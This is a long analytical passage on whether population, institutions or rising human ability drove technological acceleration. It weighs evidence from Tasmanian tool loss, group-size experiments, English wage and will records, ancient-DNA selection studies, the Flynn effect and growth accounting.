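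Another objection is that a group with less skilled net makers could practise more or accept a smaller catch instead of giving up nets. Henrich and colleagues answered that some losses are all or nothing, since a bow is useless to people who have forgotten how to make bowstrings. They also described a study of women in Tonga learning a weaving technique, in which estimates of α and β implied that the skill could decline if teachers were not skilled enough. Tongans lost the technique after European contact and began to reconstruct it from an old museum specimen.

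The definition of complexity is harder to settle. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population matters much less in such models when complexity means how strongly a technology's parts depend on one another rather than how hard the technology is to copy.

Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian archaeology for a separate paper, saying that the theory depends little on any one case. That is a fair defense of the theory, but their reply did not answer the argument about bone points and canoes.

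### Tool kits on Pacific islands

Islands offer more cases to compare than continents do. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten fisher-farmer groups in Oceania and found that larger populations had more complex tool kits. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies, including this one, that tested population against at least one rival explanation, such as mobility or the risk of food shortages. One other study, of 45 food-producing groups from several continents, also found this effect. The remaining six did not.

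Henrich and colleagues disputed the count. They said that three of the six used the same or very similar data and that another contained no empirical test. They also argued that researchers should measure how many people share information, rather than rely on a census. A band of 200 people that regularly meets its neighbours may learn from thousands. This is reasonable, but without a separate measure of contact it could be used to explain away almost any negative result. Henrich and colleagues were also partly defending their own work, since Kline and Boyd were among those who signed the reply. Mark Collard, one of the critics, had led several of the negative studies.

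The results differ between farmers and foragers. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* examined 40 food-producing groups and found that population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in their total number of parts. The risk of food shortage did not explain this link between population and tools. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that, among hunter-gatherers, several surveys have found that risk predicts tool kit complexity better than population density does. The link is therefore better supported for food-producing societies, which made up most of the world's population during the acceleration in Kremer's series.

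Even there, a correlation does not show that more people led to better tools. Better fishing gear can also feed more people, the second step of Kremer's model. Larger societies also have more specialists, who get more practice at fewer tasks. Vaesen and colleagues point out that neither of the two supportive studies allowed for this. Specialisation would be a different mechanism from Henrich's, but it would not require more intelligent people either.

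### Group size in the laboratory

Experimenters can set the size of a group themselves, which rules out the possibility that better tools made it larger. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, according to *Bigger groups make better tools* in Science News Explores. The students learned from videos how to draw an arrowhead or a fishing net in a computer game. The net was harder to draw but could earn more. In each of 15 rounds, players drew one of the two, received a score based on how much food it would catch, and then saw their teammates' designs and scores.

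Most players began with worse tools than those in the videos. By the end, groups of 8 and 16 had tools at least as good as those in the videos, with little difference between the two sizes. Smaller groups more often gave up the net.

| Players per group | Groups | Groups drawing only arrowheads at the end | Number expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.0 |
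| 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.3 |

The last column assumes that each player independently has an 80% chance of ending with the arrowhead, the estimate for a lone player in *Derex et al. reply* (Derex 2014). A pair would then give up the net 64% of the time, and a group of 16 only 3%. The actual results are close to these figures. Larger groups may have kept the net simply because they had more members who might draw it. Individual players in larger groups were somewhat more likely to use the net, but the difference was not statistically significant.

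Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups performed worse than smaller ones. Derex replied that their method treated players as independent when estimating how individuals behaved, although teammates influence one another. He also said that having more members was expected to be the main way group size affects culture. If so, the experiment is a clear example of larger groups preserving a difficult technique without improvement in individual ability. It covers only a few simple drawings over 15 rounds, however, and does not show that larger groups keep inventing faster.

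Other experiments have had mixed results on whether having more people to learn from improves skills. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger groups became better at tasks such as tying knots. But in a paper-plane experiment reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, flight distances improved over successive generations only when each participant learned from one person, rather than from two or four. Seeing more planes may have overloaded participants' memory.

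*United We Improve* (Yong, 2013) quotes Henrich's view that for complex tools "it's better to be social than smart." These experiments varied only social conditions and did not compare groups of more and less able people.

### Was ability the same everywhere?

Henrich explicitly assumes that cognitive abilities are the same across the human species. This assumption matters because α depends on the learners as well as on the skill. In his equation, better learners, with an α lower by 1.4β, would make up for losing three-quarters of the population. Researchers therefore could not tell from a record of tools alone whether a society had better learners or a larger population.

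The support for the assumption has to come from elsewhere. Henrich mentions the rapid spread of European practices through Tasmania as a sign that the island's groups were in contact with one another, but it also suggests that people could readily learn techniques they had not invented. The baskets, canoes and elaborate rituals that Vaesen and colleagues describe are evidence against any general decline in ability. Henrich also rejected the archaeologist Rhys Jones's idea of a "slow strangulation of the mind" in Tasmania. The evidence is indirect because nobody measured research ability in these populations before European contact, but neither side in the 2016 dispute explains the differences by inborn ability.

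### Other differences between the regions

Tasmania and Australia differed in much more than population. More than half of Australia is desert, while most of Tasmania has a fairly favourable climate, so an average square kilometre is not equally productive in both. The economists Ashraf and Galor found that between the years 1 and 1500, both productive land and better technology raised population density, so density is an imperfect measure of technology.

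Large landmasses also tend to have more species. Eurasia had most of the large animals that people managed to domesticate, including cattle, pigs and horses, while Australia had none. A region could therefore have developed farming early and become densely populated because of its animals and plants instead of its number of inventors. Kremer's ranking cannot separate these explanations, because it has only four or five cases and land area is correlated with both the number of species and the number of inventors.

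Contact is a further complication, because a small population can advance quickly if it receives other people's ideas. Britain fell behind after the sea separated it from the continent around 5500 BCE, and immigrants later brought farming around 4000 BCE and metalworking around 2300 BCE. Kremer counts this in favour of his model. Baldini, in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, notes that Henrich's original model did not distinguish population size from density or from the number of people each learner knows.

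These confounds cast much more doubt on population as the cause than on the case against intelligence. Better land, useful animals and wider contact can all speed up technology without making anyone more able. In Kremer's figures, population density in the Old World rose about 160-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1500, while in Australia and Tasmania it hardly changed. A worldwide rise in human ability would not explain this divergence. Ability would have had to grow much faster in the larger regions, and there is no independent evidence that it did.

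The comparison covers only the period before 1500, when technology was still advancing slowly by modern standards.

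## The Industrial Revolution in England

No society's shift from slow to fast growth is better documented than England's. Historians have building workers' wages from the thirteenth century, population figures from parish registers since 1540, and thousands of wills that list a man's property and surviving children. Some economists use the wills to argue that the English themselves changed before industrialization. England is therefore one of the few cases where a change in people, as well as in their numbers and tools, might plausibly explain an acceleration.

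### When productivity began to grow

Wages alone are a poor guide to productivity. After the Black Death of 1348, labourers became scarce and their wages rose, although nobody had found a better way to work. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, corrected for this effect to estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870.

1. As in Kremer's model, more people on the same land earn less each, so w = φ + a − αl. Here w, a and l are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and the number of workers, φ is a constant, and α measures how steeply wages fall as workers become more numerous.
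2. The plague changed the number of workers for reasons unrelated to productivity. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives an α of 0.70, so a workforce 10% smaller earns wages about 8% higher. (The 1350s are a bad comparison because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their old level.)
3. Once α is known, productivity is whatever part of the wage the number of workers does not explain.

Between 1300 and 1450 the population halved and wages rose. The population then recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same population would have earned more. Wages and population did not start to rise together until the seventeenth century.

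The fuller versions add capital, a model of population growth and, finally, a change in how heavily production depends on land. The table gives productivity growth per decade.

| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital and population growth | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With land also becoming less important | 0% | 2% | 5% |

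Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last row. In 1560 almost nine-tenths of the energy used in England and Wales came from draught animals, human muscle and firewood, all of which need land. By 1850 coal supplied 92% of a total that was 28 times as large. If a model ignores this change, the economy's reduced dependence on land appears as productivity growth. The same wage data therefore give productivity growth after 1810 that is either about five times or two and a half times as fast as before, depending on the version of the model. Bouscasse and colleagues say that whether to call the change productivity or a change in the structure of the economy depends on how detailed a model one wants.

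All versions of the model make 1600 the most likely starting date, but the simplest puts the chance that growth began before 1640 at only 60%, and before 1680 at 73%. The model allows the growth rate to change only twice and fixes the second change at 1810, so it cannot distinguish a sudden start from a gradual one. The estimate of zero growth before 1600 is also compatible with very slow growth. Kremer's world population figures would imply about 0.4% a decade, well within the margin of error.

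The economic historian Gregory Clark had earlier estimated that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500, and trace part of the disagreement to an error in the best-known version of Clark's series. There is some outside support for their view that productivity began to grow around 1600, since the share of workers in farming also began its long fall around then.

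None of this measures people's ability. Productivity here is a residual, so it includes the effects of institutions, foreign trade and colonial exploitation as well as technology.

### Explanations that leave people's abilities unchanged

In the simplest version of the estimates, productivity rose by 34% between 1600 and 1680, and growth did not jump after either the Civil War or the Glorious Revolution of 1688. This counts against a popular explanation from Douglass North and Barry Weingast, who credited the Glorious Revolution, after which the Crown shared power with Parliament and the courts, and property became more secure. Older institutions fit the timing better. Serfdom had collapsed after the Black Death, and royal courts had gradually strengthened small farmers' rights to their land. Robert Allen argues that by the sixteenth century these farmers owned enough of the land to have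 a reason to improve it.

Allen has a separate explanation for the later acceleration, based on prices. In eighteenth-century Britain wages were high and coal was cheap, so it paid to invent machines that saved labour or burned coal, such as the spinning jenny and the steam engine. An equally clever mechanic in a country with low wages and expensive fuel would have gained less from the same idea. Allen's account explains the direction invention took, but it relies on earlier growth to explain why British wages were high.

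Other historians emphasise useful knowledge. Joel Mokyr and Deirdre McCloskey argue that growth began when a culture of progress took hold, based on the idea that people can improve their condition through science and reason. Movable type spread across Europe after 1450, books became far cheaper, and literacy in England rose through the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Jeremiah Dittmar found that cities with printing grew substantially faster than otherwise similar cities. The cultural theories are hard to test against the estimates because they do not predict a definite date.

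Mass schooling came too late to start the Industrial Revolution. People born in England and Wales between 1801 and 1805 had on average 2.3 years of it, according to figures cited in *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth* (Galor and Moav, 2002). Those born in the 1850s had about five years, and those born around 1900 had nine. A skilled minority is a more plausible cause, because it could have existed even when average schooling was low. Clark and Cummins, in *Malthus to Modernity*, studied the wills of 14,865 men and treated those who signed their names as literate. Of the men who married before 1780, 90% of merchants and professionals could sign, compared with 34% of labourers and servants. England also attracted skilled craftsmen fleeing religious persecution on the Continent.

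Many of these possible causes were growing at once. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, while overseas trade expanded, literacy rose and Henry VIII's confiscation of monastic land disrupted the land market. Better dating can rule out a cause that came too late, but it cannot show how much each of several simultaneous causes contributed.

### Survival of the richest

Clark's own explanation is that people changed. In a Malthusian economy, families with more income can raise more children. If the traits that made parents prosperous also pass to their children, by genes or upbringing, those traits spread. Clark (2008), in *Genetically Capitalist?*, claimed that England was unusual because economic success had led to large families there since at least 1250, whereas in some other pre-industrial societies success in violence did. Bowles (2007), in *Commentary on Clark, Gregory,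 A Farewell to Alms*, summarises these traits as diligence, patience and prudence.

The wills support the first step. *Survival of the Richest* (Clark and Hamilton, 2006) found that in 1585–1638 the richest men left twice as many children as the poorest. In Clark and Cummins's larger sample, among men who married before 1780, the richest tenth left 4.2 surviving children and the poorest tenth left 2.4. The economy offered few new places at the top, so many of these extra children had to move down. Merchants' sons became petty traders, and craftsmen's sons became labourers.

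*Malthus and Darwin*, a draft chapter of Clark's book *A Farewell to Alms*, traces the pattern back to the Middle Ages. Royal officials recorded the heirs of people who held land directly from the Crown. In periods when the population was stable or growing, these tenants left about 1.8 surviving sons, nearly double the average. The highest aristocracy were much less successful at reproducing. About a quarter of aristocratic deaths between 1330 and 1479 were violent, and from 1480 to 1679 the group barely replaced itself.

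*Childlessness, Celibacy and Net Fertility in Pre-Industrial England* (de la Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf, 2017) accounts for people who never married or had no children, and argues that the middle class, not the rich, had the advantage. Clark and Cummins found that rich men were less likely than poor men to die unmarried, which would strengthen the case for the rich having the advantage. But only a minority of men left wills, and the poor men who did may have been atypical.

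The second step, inheritance, has much weaker support. Clark concedes that if prosperity came from luck or from traits that children do not inherit, larger families among the rich would have had no lasting effect on the population. He reports from 72 pairs of wills that rich fathers tended to have rich sons. However, a rich man's son typically ended up with about half his father's wealth, counting his bride's dowry, so wealth would run in families even if character did not. Literacy was the trait in the wills closest to mental skill, but once Clark and Cummins controlled for wealth, literate men had no more surviving children than illiterate ones.

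### Galor and Moav's model

The economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav had already put natural selection into a growth model. Families in the model inherit a preference between having many children and investing more in each one. A parent's satisfaction is (1−γ) ln c + γ(ln n + β ln h), where c is consumption, n is the number of children, h is each child's skill, and γ is the weight on children. Families differ only in β, the weight they give to skill relative to number. Economic growth then takes off in stages.

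1. In a poor economy, families with a high β raise more skilled children, who earn more. Income limits family size, so these children can support more children of their own.
2. As such families become more common, average skill rises and technology improves faster.
3. Faster change makes education more valuable, so even families with a low β invest more in it, and technology speeds up further.
4. Once people are rich enough that income no longer limits family size, families with a low β have more children again. Growth continues, because education still pays.

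The model leaves out the effect of population size on invention, and a change in the mix of families is still enough to produce the takeoff. In the model, earlier bursts of technological progress faded because too few families valued education enough to keep them going.

Intelligence plays almost no part in Galor and Moav's theory or in Clark's. Galor and Moav say that intelligence rose in the transition to *Homo sapiens*, but their model concerns differences in preference among *Homo sapiens*. Clark's theory concerns diligence and patience, which might increase how much a person discovers in a year and so overlap with research ability. Neither theory requires anyone to have ideas that their ancestors could not have had.

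Galor and Moav admit that their hypothesis is difficult to confirm with the historical data. As anecdotal support, they mention that European universities grew much faster than the population from the eleventh century onwards. The wills fit their model in one respect, because richer men had more children before the Industrial Revolution. But the model implies that this link should disappear or reverse among families living comfortably above subsistence. In Clark and Cummins's data, the number of children kept rising all the way to the richest tenth.

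### How much could selection have done?

A standard formula from animal breeding estimates the change in a trait's average per generation as h² × S. Heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation among people that is associated with genetic differences they can pass on. Selection, S, is the trait's average among parents, counting each parent once per surviving child, minus the average for their whole generation.

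If heritability is 0.4 and selection is 0.05 standard deviations each generation, the average rises by 0.02 standard deviations a generation. After 20 generations, or about 600 years, it has risen by 0.4 standard deviations, which is six points on an IQ-like scale.

The assumed strength of selection is reasonable. If the number of surviving children rises evenly from 2.4 in the poorest tenth to 4.2 in the richest, selection on wealth itself is about 0.17 standard deviations. Selection on a trait that has a correlation of 0.3 with wealth would then be 0.05 standard deviations if wives resembled their husbands in the trait, or half that if only the husbands were selected. The heritability of such a trait in medieval England is unknown.

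A six-point rise in the average would make exceptional people much more common, so it might transform an economy even though it sounds small. The table assumes a bell curve that moves up by 0.4 standard deviations without changing its width.

| Level on the old scale | People above it before, per million | People above it after, per million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 500,000 | 655,000 | 1.3 |
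| +2 standard deviations | 22,750 | 54,800 | 2.4 |
| +3 standard deviations | 1,350 | 4,660 | 3.5 |
| +4 standard deviations | 32 | 159 | 5.0 |

If most important inventions came from people above the old +3 mark, a barely noticeable rise in the average would have multiplied the supply of inventors by about 3.5. So a small change in the average is not enough reason to dismiss selection.

The same arithmetic applies to anything else that increases the number of exceptional people who can contribute. England's population grew about fourfold between 1600 and 1850, which quadruples the number of people above any given level of ability without any genetic change. Among labourers and servants who left wills, the literate share rose from 34% for men who married before 1780 to 56% for those who married in the following century, so a gifted labourer was more likely to be able to read. The size of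 the increase alone therefore does not settle whether selection mattered. Direct evidence about genes, and about when and where the change happened, is more informative.

### What ancient DNA adds

Geneticists can now look for selection in the remains of people who lived through the period. Akbari, Perry and colleagues analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, as well as 6,438 modern people, in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (*Nature*, 2026). They calculated polygenic scores, which add up many genetic variants, each weighted by its association with a trait today. Over the last 10,000 years, the average score rose by 0.74 standard deviations for intelligence tests, 0.63 for years of schooling, and 1.12 for household income.

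The main statistical danger is that migration can look like selection, because when farmers or herders moved into Europe, they changed the frequency of many variants at once. The study therefore tested whether the date at which someone lived helped predict their variants after allowing for how closely everyone in the sample was related. A simple analysis found an extremely strong trend in the score for height, but the trend disappeared after this correction.

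The schooling result held up in other checks. The researchers found it again when they weighted the variants by their effects in East Asian studies, whose results cannot reflect the history of migration into Europe. They also found a weaker version using weights from studies that compare members of the same family, which separate a variant's effect on a person from the effect of their childhood home. The evidence that natural selection changed the frequency of these variants is fairly strong.

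It is much weaker evidence that people became more able. The weights come from modern industrial societies, and for most of the 10,000 years nobody in the region went to school or took a test. A variant that helps a child today sit through lessons may have had a different effect on a Bronze Age herder. The variants associated with more schooling overlap heavily with those associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism and raised the schooling score as a side effect. When the researchers split the schooling score into a cognitive and a non-cognitive part, both had risen, and they could not tell which had risen more. They found no trend in the score for brain volume.

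The units are also easy to misread, because a rise of one standard deviation in a score predicts a rise of much less than one standard deviation in the trait. If a score accounted for 10% of the variation in test results, a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score would predict a rise of 0.23 standard deviations in the results, or 3.5 IQ points, and only for people living in modern conditions. Variants that the score misses may have changed too, so 3.5 points is not an upper limit.

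Akbari and colleagues' most important finding for the Industrial Revolution is that most of the rise in all three scores occurred before about 2,000 years ago, after which the trend approaches zero. Even averaged over the whole 10,000 years, the intelligence score rose by only about 0.002 standard deviations a generation, roughly a tenth of the rate in the calculation above (the units are not quite the same). The data show no sign of a brief burst of selection in England after 1250, but they cannot exclude one because they cover a whole region over a very long period.

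### Timing and geography

If selection had run at the assumed rate from 1250, the share of people above the old +3 mark would have doubled by 1600, after about 12 of the 20 generations, yet productivity had not measurably grown. Growth then began, most likely within a few decades, while each generation of selection would have raised that share by only about 7%. A slow cause can have a sudden effect if it crosses a threshold, as in Galor and Moav's model. But then the threshold explains when growth began, and many other slow changes, including population growth and the spread of literacy, could have crossed one.

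The end of the fertility gap is also a problem for Clark's theory. Among men who married after 1780, Clark and Cummins found about 3.2 surviving children at every level of wealth. This kind of selection therefore stopped just before productivity growth sped up again, so it cannot have driven the further acceleration of the nineteenth century. At most, it could have prepared the people who started that acceleration. In Iceland, geneticists found that selection lowered the genetic score for schooling over the past century, while technology kept advancing.

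Selection can explain why England industrialised first only if it was stronger there than elsewhere. But Clark's *Urbanization, Health and Income in Malthusian Europe* describes survival of the richest as a feature of Europe in general, though especially of England. Cummins studied four French villages and also found that the rich had larger families in those where fertility was still high. The ancient-DNA trends likewise cover all of western Eurasia. A cause that many countries shared cannot by itself explain why one of them led, whereas cheap coal and high wages at least differed from place to place.

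Growth also came and went elsewhere much faster than genes could change. Historians describe long periods of prosperity in ancient Greece, Song China, the Islamic world and seventeenth-century Holland. Industry spread from Britain to Germany, the United States and Japan within about a century, or three to four generations. Selection at the assumed rate would move average ability by less than 0.1 standard deviations in that time. This suggests that most of the later growth depended on techniques that people with quite different histories could learn. Ability may still have mattered to the first breakthrough, since inventing a steam engine is harder than using one.

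A better test would compare genetic samples from England between 1250 and 1850 with samples from places that industrialised later. Even that would measure genetic variants rather than mental ability. Nobody tested ability directly until the twentieth century, when average scores rose far too quickly for natural selection to explain the rise.

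## Rising intelligence test scores in the twentieth century

Psychologists have tested intelligence since the early twentieth century, so for this period there is a direct, if imperfect, measure of it, whereas skulls and wills are only indirect evidence. Scores rose steeply for most of the century. Yet the rate of economic growth in the United States, a technological leader throughout, hardly changed. If higher scores meant that inventors were more able, one would expect technological progress to have sped up.

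### How the rise came to light

Before publishing an IQ test, its makers give it to a large sample meant to represent the population, and set that sample's average at 100. When they publish a new edition, they test a new sample and set the average at 100 again. Average IQ on up-to-date norms therefore stays at 100 even if ability rises. Researchers can see a rise only when people take an old test, or when a country uses the same test for decades.

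Researchers noticed in the 1930s and 1940s that people were scoring above the old test norms, but most blamed unrepresentative samples or other statistical artefacts. In the 1980s James Flynn documented the rise systematically, first in the United States and then in other countries, and it became known as the Flynn effect. According to the magazine Reason, Flynn found that American scores had risen by 14 points between 1932 and 1978. The psychologist Ulric Neisser calculated, according to Wikipedia's article *Flynn effect*, that American children of 1932 would average only 80 on later norms, and nearly a quarter would appear "deficient". Neisser thought it remained controversial whether intelligence itself had risen.

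*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people from 1909 to 2013. IQ gains differed by type of test.

| Type of test | Typical task | Gain per decade (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | Continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4.1 |
| Spatial | Recognise a cube after it has been turned | 3.0 |
| Full-scale | A mixture of tasks | 2.8 |
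| Crystallized | Name the capital of a country | 2.1 |

Full-scale scores rose unevenly, by 0.8 points a decade early in the century, 7.2 from the 1920s to 1935, 2.1 until 1947, 3.0 until 1976 and 2.3 after that. Crystallized scores almost stopped rising after 1987.

At 2.8 points a decade, scores rise by about eight points in a 30-year generation, whereas the selection rate assumed earlier for England would produce 0.3 points. Pietschnig and Voracek considered other causes, including schooling, nutrition, infectious disease, lead in the blood and a greater readiness to guess on multiple-choice questions. They had little doubt that schooling contributed, but studies that controlled for it still found substantial gains, and even infants' scores had risen. New technology does not fully explain the gains either, since children in rural Kenya gained about 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998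 with little access to modern visual media.

### Scores that fell again

The rise has since stopped or reversed in several countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men born between 1940 and 2000, cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012.

Norway has some of the best evidence, because it tested nearly all young men for military service. The average score rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989. Some researchers suggested that such declines were genetic. In their view, less able parents had been having more children all along, but improvements in schools and health had hidden the effect until schools and health stopped improving.

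In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this idea by comparing brothers. Full brothers inherit their genes from the same two parents, and younger brothers do not systematically inherit better or worse genes than older ones. A genetic decline should therefore appear between families but not within them.

A simple comparison of brothers showed the rise, the turning point and the fall, although the fall was much smaller than between families. Bratsberg and Rogeberg then allowed for changes in the effect of birth order and for the tendency of a high scorer's brother to score closer to the average. They also corrected for missing scores, which had become more common, especially among men whose brothers scored low. After these adjustments, the trends within and between families matched. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*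 (2019), their plain-language account, adds that low-scoring men had not had more children than others. Bratsberg and Rogeberg concluded that the environment caused both the rise and the fall, but could not tell which part of it was responsible.

Scores are not falling everywhere. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* puts the American gain at about three points a decade for roughly a century, with improvements in abstract reasoning and vocabulary but declines in rote calculation. The newest meta-analysis, *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, covers more than 3,000 score changes up to 2025. The trends range from a loss of 0.11 points a year to a gain of 0.30 depending on the ability, so a single figure for the rise in intelligence hides these differences.

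### What a gain of 28 points would mean

Suppose nevertheless that average ability really rose by 28 points in a century and that the bell curve moved up without changing its width.

| Level on the old norms | Share above it before | Share above it after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 97% | 1.9 |
| 130 | 2.3% | 45% | 20 |
| 145 | 0.13% | 13% | 95 |
| 160 | 0.003% | 1.6% | 520 |

Nearly half the population would now reach a level that one person in 44 used to reach. By the same arithmetic, 45% of people a century ago would score below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability, on today's norms. It is hard to believe that so many of the generation that spread electricity, cars and aircraft were intellectually disabled.

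Growth in American income per person changed much less. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) gives 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95% from 1950 to 1994. Within the second period, growth was 2.2% in the 1950s and 1960s and 1.74% after 1970. This timing only partly matches the rise in test scores. The children of the 1920s and 1930s, when scores rose fastest, were in mid-career during the faster growth of the 1950s and 1960s. But scores kept rising at about three points a decade until the mid-1970s, and the people tested in those years spent most of their working lives in the slower period.

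A larger supply of high scorers would not necessarily have produced more researchers, because laboratories employ few people. About 0.25% of American workers did research in 1950, and just over 0.75% did in 1993. If those jobs had always gone to the highest scorers, the lowest-scoring researcher would have had an IQ of about 142 in 1950 and about 137 in 1993, by each year's norms. The 1993 score is equivalent to 149 on the 1950 norms. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the United States tripled the share of its workforce in research and raised the entry standard, yet growth did not speed up.

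### Do the tests still measure the same thing?

Comparing generations by their scores makes sense only if the test works the same way for each generation. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. It requires that two people with the same underlying ability, whenever they were born, can expect the same score on every part of the test.

A simple model of a person's score on one part of a test is x = a + bg + e, where g is general ability, b is how strongly that part depends on it, a is the part's baseline, and e is random error. If a and b stay the same from one generation to the next, a rise of Δg in average ability raises the average score on that part by bΔg. For a test with three parts, with b equal to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, a ten-point rise in general ability should raise the average scores by 8, 7 and 6 points. If the actual gains are 2, 1 and 15, general ability alone cannot explain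 them. The third part must have become easier for people of the same general ability, perhaps because more of them had seen similar puzzles.

Gains in intelligence test scores have often been uneven across the parts of a test. *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) examined gains on five tests, three of them with new Dutch data, and found that measurement invariance failed between generations. Some parts of the tests had shifted and others had not.

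The Norwegian armed forces have used the same three-part test since 1954, so changes in the questions can't explain the changes in scores. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree found in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (2025) that the rise up to 1993 came mainly from the part in which people complete patterns of abstract figures, and the later decline mainly from word comprehension and arithmetic. They could not attribute either change to general ability. Bratsberg and Rogeberg's conclusion that the environment caused both changes still holds, but the environment probably raised and lowered particular skills rather than general ability.

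Changes in daily life can affect how well people answer the same questions. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that Storsve and colleagues attributed the Norwegian decline to outdated vocabulary questions and people's reliance on digital tools for calculation. Someone who has always had a calculator may do worse at mental arithmetic and still solve more problems in practice. The review also cautions that a failure of invariance does not rule out a real decline in ability. The same must hold for a real rise, but the failure does mean that a 28-point gain in scores cannot be treated as an equal gain in general ability.

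### Were the gains useful for research?

Narrower gains could still have helped inventors. Scores rose most on fluid tests, which are supposed to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems with little prior knowledge. That seems closer to research than recalling facts does. Pietschnig and Voracek mention real-world signs of rising intelligence collected by Robert Howard, including younger top chess players and growing numbers of patents and scientific articles. But the number of researchers was also growing rapidly, which would have increased patents and articles even if each researcher had been no more able than before.

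Pietschnig and Voracek also found that full-scale, crystallized and spatial scores rose more where income per person grew faster. The link was negligible for fluid scores, where one would expect it to be strongest if better reasoning had been driving growth. For the other scores, prosperity may have led to more schooling and so to higher scores, or the causation may run in the opposite direction.

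Average scores are also a poor guide to the people most likely to do research. In Denmark the gains from the 1950s to the 1980s were especially large among low scorers. If a country's rise came entirely from the bottom half, the share of people scoring above 130 would not change. Most of Norway's gain occurred on the figure test, which measures poorly at the top of the scale and may have a ceiling, so it would be poor at detecting an increase in exceptional ability.

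The absence of a general rise in intelligence is weaker evidence against growing research ability than it first appears, because research is specialised work. A chemist who became better at the reasoning chemistry needs, and worse at everything else, would have more research ability without any rise in general intelligence. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns* (2024) found that different mental abilities have become less strongly correlated, possibly because people increasingly specialise. *Executive function Flynn effects are independent of psychometric g in aging populations*, which studied older Europeans tested between 2005 and 2022, also separates gains in particular skills from general ability.

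### Jones's growth accounting

American output per hour grew by an average of 2% a year between 1950 and 1993, and Jones divided that growth among its sources.

1. The average schooling of American adults rose from about 8.5 to 12.5 years. Studies of wages suggest that each extra year makes a worker about 7% more productive, so four years add about 28%.
2. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in France, West Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States grew by 4.8% a year. About 1.2 points of that came from a growing workforce and 3.6 points from a rising share of workers in research.
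3. After subtracting schooling and a small contribution from capital, Jones credited the remaining growth to these researchers' ideas, and divided it in the same proportions as the growth in their number.

| Source | Points of growth a year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.63 | 32% |
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.97 | 49% |
| Larger workforce | 0.32 | 16% |
| Capital and other changes | 0.08 | 3% |

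*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) divides the growth in income per person since the 1950s more roughly. Of the 2 percentage points of annual growth, schooling accounts for 0.5, a larger share of workers in research for 0.7, population growth for 0.3 and a larger share of people having jobs for 0.2. The remaining 0.3 comes from better use of talent, especially as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined.

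Most of these changes did not make anyone more intelligent. As the share of workers in research grows, people who would once have done other jobs now look for ideas. Less discrimination lets people use ability they already had. More schooling comes closest to a rise in ability, since it may improve test scores as well as knowledge. The schooling figure may therefore include part of the Flynn effect. But test scores and schooling are not interchangeable. *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts* found that the link between Norwegian men's scores and their education weakened steadily, though it is still moderate to strong.

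Jones assumed, rather than found, that researchers' ability stayed the same, on the grounds that anyone hired as a researcher must already have a certain level of education. His method attributes all the remaining growth to the number of researchers, so it would count any contribution from rising ability as an effect of having more researchers.

### Could harder problems have hidden a rise in ability?

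Jones's equation can show how much might be hidden there. In his model, the growth that ideas contribute equals the growth rate of research effort divided by β, which measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. This assumes that λ, the allowance for duplicated work, is 1. Between 1950 and 1993, ideas contributed about 1.29 percentage points of growth a year. The table shows the effect of adding a 12-point gain in researchers' IQ over those 43 years, under different assumptions about how much each IQ point raises a researcher's output.

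| Extra output per IQ point | Output per researcher by 1993, from ability alone | Share of US growth due to ability | β needed to fit the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | unchanged | 0% | 3.7 |
| 1% | 1.1 times | 4% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 1.8 times | 14% | 4.8 |
| 10% | 3.1 times | 23% | 5.8 |

All four rows produce the same economic growth. They differ only in how much harder ideas became to find, and estimates of that are too imprecise to show which row is right. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) used figures that imply a β of about 2.6 with no change in ability. The gap between that and the 3.7 in the first row is as large as the gap between the first and third rows.

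So steady growth is poor evidence that ability stayed the same. The number of researchers in the five countries rose about eightfold between 1950 and 1993, and growth did not accelerate then either. If steady growth showed that ability had not risen, it would also show that the number of researchers had not risen.

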